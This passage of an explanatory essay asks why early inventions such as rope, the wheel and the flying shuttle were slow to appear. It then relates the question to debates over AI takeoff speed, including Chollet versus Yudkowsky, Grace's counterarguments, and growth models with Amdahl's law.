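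That is a good objection to the original result, though it doesn't prove the opposite. Participants had read the previous person's theory, so copying may explain some of the improvement in the theories. They were also mostly university students who had learned some physics, and they set the weights on a screen without touching the wheel.

For Grace's question, a bigger limitation is that nobody in the experiment could invent anything. The Gothenburg version had 12 positions for each weight, giving 20,736 possible settings, and the task was to find a good one. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* gives an example of the limits of such improvement. Chimpanzees sharpen branches with their teeth to make crude spears. Better biting could make the spears sharper, but biting also crushes and wets the fibers, so past a certain point a sharper spear requires a different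 way of working wood.

The experimenters had also told everyone what to improve, but Grace suggests in a follow-up that posing the question is a large part of inventing. People notice what they can do with the things around them, and they often discover a new possibility only by accident. Once it is familiar, it looks obvious, which may be why modern people overestimate how quickly they would have invented rope. Cord turned out to be too old, however, to be a good example of slow invention.

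### Reasons not to bother

A family that moves camp every few weeks has to carry everything it owns, so a heavy device must be very useful to be worth keeping. Writing weighs little, but most of the earliest Mesopotamian tablets record goods, and a small band with no stores or debts has few accounts to keep. If the 40,000-year-old signs were conventional marks, people may still not have needed a script until there were granaries and temples to manage.

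Trying something new can also be dangerous. Suppose a new way of fishing has a one-in-ten chance of increasing a family's food by a fifth, but the family loses ten days' food if it fails. On average, the extra food makes up for the loss in about 15 months. A family with a month's food in store should try it, but one with five days' food would go hungry nine times out of ten. Economists call this a poverty trap, since the people who most need the improvement are the least able to risk trying it.

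It is less clear whether Stone Age people were that poor. Koppl and colleagues cite evidence that they may have lived about as well as most people did before the Industrial Revolution. Poverty also doesn't explain well why people failed to invent cord, since anyone can try making it from a strip of bark in an evening. It is a more plausible explanation for the lack of things that take months of work by a skilled craftsperson, whom others have to feed.

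Other people could punish an inventor or take the gains. Grace's readers suggested that someone who used a labor-saving device might look lazy and also embarrass others who worked less productively. Crawford notes that people still frowned on such devices in the 1600s. Koppl and his colleagues retell a story from Petronius, a Roman satirist, about a craftsman who showed the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass. After making sure nobody else knew the secret, the emperor had him killed, because the glass would have made gold worthless. The story is probably fiction, but it shows that Romans could imagine why an inventor might hide an invention. In the combinatorial model, theft of an inventor's gains lowers P and so delays the takeoff.

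Social explanations are hard to test. A reader of Crawford's essay complained that social context could account for any delay, and the complaint is fair unless someone specifies in advance which customs should slow which inventions. For example, if foragers share food equally, the inventor of a better trap might get little personal reward, but the whole group would still gain from copying it. Sharing should therefore reduce the number of new devices more than it slows their spread.

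### Ideas behind their time

An invention held up only by a missing part or material should appear fairly soon after the last one becomes available, while an invention that people had little reason to make may appear long afterward, when the reward changes. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls inventions that people could have made much earlier "ideas behind their time".

In Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), Tabarrok describes a survey in which the writer Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to assess whether each of many inventions could have come earlier. Most could not have come much earlier. The airplane needed a light, powerful engine, which became available around 1880, so the Wright brothers were only about fifteen years late in 1903. The exceptions included the stethoscope, general anesthesia and reinforced concrete. The first stethoscope was a rolled sheet of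 paper, and doctors had long wanted to know what was happening inside their patients' chests.

The survey is good evidence that prerequisites matter in periods with many inventors. It is weaker evidence that they mattered in the Stone Age, when a thousand years might pass before the right person tried.

The flying shuttle is the best-known candidate for an invention that came late for no clear reason. John Kay invented it in 1733 to let a weaver send the thread across the loom by pulling a cord. The historian Anton Howes, whose essay appears in Crawford's list on The Roots of Progress, found no technological, economic, legal or social barrier to making it earlier. His finding counts against missing prerequisites as an explanation, and also against weak incentives, since weavers would have gained from the shuttle for centuries. The delay fits the suggestion that people seldom look for improvements,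 even in work they do every day.

The bicycle looked similar at first. Karl Drais's early version, which the rider pushed along with both feet, was made of wood with iron tires, both ancient materials. Then Nick Szabo pointed out to Crawford that it reportedly had brass bearings, which may have been essential for reducing friction. Crawford now thinks that materials, manufacturing and the size of the market explain most of the delay.

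Crawford uses the bearings as an example in *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, an essay on the evidence needed to claim that an invention could have come earlier. Anyone making that claim has to check every part, material and manufacturing process, and the invention must be cheap and reliable enough to use. Hero's engine, an ancient Greek steam turbine, fails this test. By one analysis, James Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times as much torque.

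Before concluding that an invention could not have come earlier, Crawford wants evidence of strong demand, several earlier attempts, and a new component that made a large, measurable difference. His model case is the electronic computer. Governments wanted fast calculation during the Second World War, and engineers had already built slower machines. Vacuum tubes let the ENIAC of 1945 multiply numbers over 2,000 times faster than the electromechanical Harvard Mark I.

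By these standards, the case that the wheel required metal tools is still weak. Archaeologists have no failed carts from before metalworking to compare with later ones, and any wooden ones would mostly have rotted. But someone could test the claim by trying to make a load-bearing axle with stone tools and measuring how far a cart can travel on it.

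## What the slow start implies for forecasts of AI progress

Grace's follow-up post, *why everything might have taken so long*, never mentions AI, but readers made the connection. AI adds a lot of thinking to the world, and how much that speeds up invention depends on what was holding invention back.

In AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), a podcast interview, Grace described a page on the AI Impacts site that collects arguments for fast progress around the point when AI reaches human level. She distinguished this from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems. Progress could jump without that loop if one modest improvement mattered a lot. People who expect a jump often point to human evolution. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but humans have developed far more advanced technology.

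### What each explanation predicts

AI could restore the feedback between population and technology in Kremer's model, which ended when richer people began having fewer children. A company that earns more can buy more chips and run more copies of its software. The resulting hyperbolic growth can still be slow for decades. Suppose the number of AI researchers grows in step with technology, and technology starts out growing at 2 percent a year. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the one after that 6.25, and the curve reaches infinity after 50 years.

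Copying software also avoids the loss of skills in Henrich's model, because a copied program performs as well as the original. But a person or another program still has to find any improvements.

If missing prerequisites were the obstacle, extra thinking would soon be held up by the need for experiments, materials and machines. Penicillin is an example of a delay that Crawford considers normal in The Roots of Progress. Alexander Fleming discovered it in mold in 1928, but Howard Florey's laboratory in Oxford did not begin serious work on turning it into a drug until 1939, and treated its first patient in early 1941. Few people worked on the problem for most of the ten years before 1939, so a supply of tireless researchers could have saved much of that time. They could have saved less of the last two years, when the team had to grow the mold, extract the drug and test it on mice.

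The other delay is the gap of more than fifty years between Thomas Newcomen's steam engine and James Watt's. Watt thought of his main improvement, a separate condenser, in 1765. His engines went into commercial use only in 1776, partly because he needed John Wilkinson's new machine for boring cylinders accurately. More thinkers might have found the condenser decades earlier, but they would have had to wait for the boring machine or invent it too.

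Weak incentives would lead to many inventions that nobody uses. Crawford isn't surprised by long waits for things without a huge market, such as wheels on suitcases. Cheap AI research should lead to many of these inventions sooner, because an invention that takes a day's work needs far fewer buyers to be worth developing than one that takes a year's. People would still have to adopt them. Even ridesharing apps, which had plenty of willing customers, became successful only several years after smartphones did.

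If early people lacked a few basic concepts or mental abilities, a small mental improvement could have large effects. An AI slightly better than a human might then leave humans as far behind as humans left other apes. The Stone Age gives this forecast little support, since no burst of invention followed the appearance of modern minds, but the comparison with other apes is harder to dismiss.

Grace later argued against one common reading of that comparison in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which lists holes in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. One of her objections is that humans owe their power largely to sharing and accumulating discoveries, and much less to individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age had a much harder life than an average American has today. So an AI could be smarter than any one person without being more powerful than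 humanity. But unlike the Stone Age genius, a new AI can learn from what humans have already written down.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has a different reply, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines. For most of apes' history, natural selection didn't favor the ability to build technology, so this ability could improve sharply once it began to affect survival. AI developers are already trying to make their systems useful, so they should make the same gains gradually. This seems a good reason to expect fewer jumps, though developers can also overlook an easy improvement for years.

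### Chollet and Yudkowsky

On November 27, 2017, a month before Grace's post, the AI researcher François Chollet published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered nine days later in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Yudkowsky had coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for a system that could start such an explosion.

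In AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet argues that most human intelligence lies in civilization, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions, rather than in individual brains. A gifted person 10,000 years ago probably spoke one language with fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. The same brain in a modern university could do modern science. Chollet adds that if brains were decisive, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they mostly don't. He therefore rejects the idea that an AI with general problem-solving ability might build a better AI than people can, and then repeat the process. He thinks civilization as a whole may build a superhuman AI, but that AI could no more build its successor alone than one person could build that AI.

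Chollet also regards self-improvement as ordinary. People use robots to build better robots, invest profits to make more profits, and use science to develop better scientific tools. In each case, he argues, another part of the system becomes a bottleneck. Scientists need longer training as knowledge grows, they specialize more narrowly, and they have more trouble coordinating. He believes this is why science has advanced at a roughly linear pace even though its resources have grown exponentially.

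Yudkowsky agrees that a mind needs surroundings and experience, but denies that it must need a lot of either. Human Go players learn from a vast stock of past games and from stronger players. The program AlphaGo Zero started with neither and became far better than any human after playing against itself for three days.

Chollet had also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that the real world is not a random sample of possible problems, because it has patterns. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

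(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives a probability of about two-thirds for heads. It can learn any bias without being given it in advance, but it can't learn that heads and tails alternate, which a person would notice at once. So Yudkowsky is clearly right that some learners are more general than others in a world with patterns, and that the theorem doesn't imply humans are the most general.

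He thinks exceptional people reveal little about the limits of intelligence, because all humans have nearly the same brain. If a complex mental ability needed ten parts, and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for evolution to build on. John von Neumann therefore can't have had mental machinery that other people lacked entirely. Chollet's reasoning, applied to the cleverest chimpanzees, would imply that no human could reach the moon.

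Yudkowsky also suspects that civilization has to be large partly because people combine their thinking so badly. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated online, led by four chess masters. People share ideas through slow speech, and every child has to learn from the beginning, whereas the knowledge in software can be copied.

The long wait for the cart supports Chollet's claim that a modern brain is not enough. But Chollet goes further and writes that our brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. The slow start can't establish that, because nobody knows how quickly better brains would have gone through the same steps. AlphaGo Zero doesn't settle the matter in Yudkowsky's favor either. It could play 4.9 million games in three days because a computer can play out a game of Go very quickly, whereas somebody learning to make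 rope has to wait for the bark to soak.

Yudkowsky and those who claim that progress is linear may be measuring different things. He responds that the world economy has grown exponentially. Suppose scientists make ten important advances every decade, and each raises output by 2 percent. The total number of advances then grows linearly, while output grows exponentially, by about 22 percent a decade. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that science has progressed linearly in recent history, though he blames bureaucracy for this.

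Yudkowsky's most persuasive argument is a thought experiment in which AI researchers can think 1,000 times faster inside a simulation, with computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI might then progress only 50 times faster, but he finds it hard to believe that it would progress no faster at all. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, disagrees with Chollet for a similar reason, arguing that more and faster simulated humans would speed up discovery.

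### Research that speeds itself up

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Faster research leads to an explosion only if it keeps making research faster. A simple growth model helps show what such forecasts depend on.

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, starting at 1. Doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, and these do all the research on AI software. Improvements also get harder to find, so that each doubling of A multiplies the difficulty of further progress by 2^d. The growth rate of A is then

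k × A^(1 − d)

where k is the growth rate at the start. Each doubling takes 2^(d − 1) times as long as the one before it. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| d | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 1.41 times as long | 75 years |

Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient. When d is 0.5, growth is hyperbolic and A becomes infinite after about 3.4 years. No real software can do this, so some physical limit would have to end the process earlier. When d is 1.5, the same feedback loop between AI and AI research produces slower and slower progress. An observer who saw only the first year could not tell these cases apart.

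Kremer's basic model in effect sets d to zero, since each person's chance of inventing something never falls in it. Archaeologists can't estimate a better value from the Stone Age because they would need to know how much effort went into each new tool, including failed attempts, and people left no record of that.

### How much a bottleneck costs

The model also assumes that AI research consists entirely of work that AI can do. Suppose instead that thinking takes up a share f of the time in a research project and becomes s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project becomes faster by a factor of

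1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If thinking takes 80 percent of a 100-day project and becomes 100 times faster, the project still needs 20 days for everything else, plus 0.8 days for thinking. That makes the whole project about 4.8 times faster. Computer engineers call this limit on the overall speedup Amdahl's law.

| Share of time spent thinking | Speedup if thinking is 100 times faster | Speedup if thinking takes no time |
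|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 50.3 | 100 |

Adding the bottleneck to the growth model prevents A from becoming infinite. In the case most favorable to an explosion, d is zero and the first doubling takes a year. If AI can do all the research, A becomes infinite after two years. If AI can do only 80 percent of it, the ten doublings take about four years, and no doubling ever takes less than about three months. Growth is still extremely fast, but it approaches an exponential curve. If improvements also get harder to find, growth eventually slows, however quickly it began.

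Amdahl's law can be too pessimistic, because people rearrange their work around whatever is scarce. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guesses that minds 1,000 times faster would bring a fiftyfold gain, and that computers 1,000 times faster would speed up AI research by at most a factor of five. Under Amdahl's law, the first guess means that thinking takes up 98 percent of research time. A gain close to five from faster computers would require computing to take up another 80 percent, for a total of 178 percent. Both guesses could still be right if researchers adapt, and Yudkowsky expects his fast thinkers to choose smaller experiments that need less computing. In the 100-day project, better planning that halved the other 20 days would raise the speedup from 4.8 to about 9.3.

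The law can also overestimate progress when several teams share equipment. If five teams each spend 20 percent of their time in the same laboratory, they already keep it fully occupied. Faster thinking would give them more ideas to test, but they could not finish more projects until somebody built another laboratory.

Fields of research differ in how long they have to wait for physical experiments. Mathematicians need no laboratory, and a computer can check a fully formal proof. In medicine, a trial that follows patients for five years takes at least five years, however quickly researchers design it. AI should speed up mathematics much more than medicine if physical prerequisites are the main limit on progress, and by more similar amounts if the main limit is the number of minds.

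AI could also remove some of the bottlenecks, for example by designing and running automated laboratories. That would increase the share of research that AI can do. In the table, raising that share from 80 to 99 percent makes the speedup ten times as large. But people would first have to build the laboratories, so the missing machines are another prerequisite for faster progress.

### Why the Stone Age can't give a date

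Even someone who knew exactly why the wheel took so long would have trouble using that to predict the year of any event in AI, because there is no way to convert a thousand years of Stone Age life into years of work by AI researchers. Any forecast with a date needs values for d and f, which people can estimate only by studying current research.

The causes are also uncertain. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* criticizes the common argument that human culture took off because children are unusually good at absorbing knowledge. Children do learn far more from their elders than young chimpanzees do, but this ability may have developed as culture grew rather than setting off its growth. Similarly, the loyalty and harmlessness that distinguish chihuahuas from wolves developed during domestication. Human history also happened only once, and brains, language, group size and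 tools all changed during it, so their effects are hard to separate.

The dispute over how suddenly AI will improve may also matter less for forecast dates than it seems. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes its arguments as speculative, and working through them moved its author only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff. The post notes that Christiano, who expects continuous progress, still expects it to be much faster than in any mainstream view.
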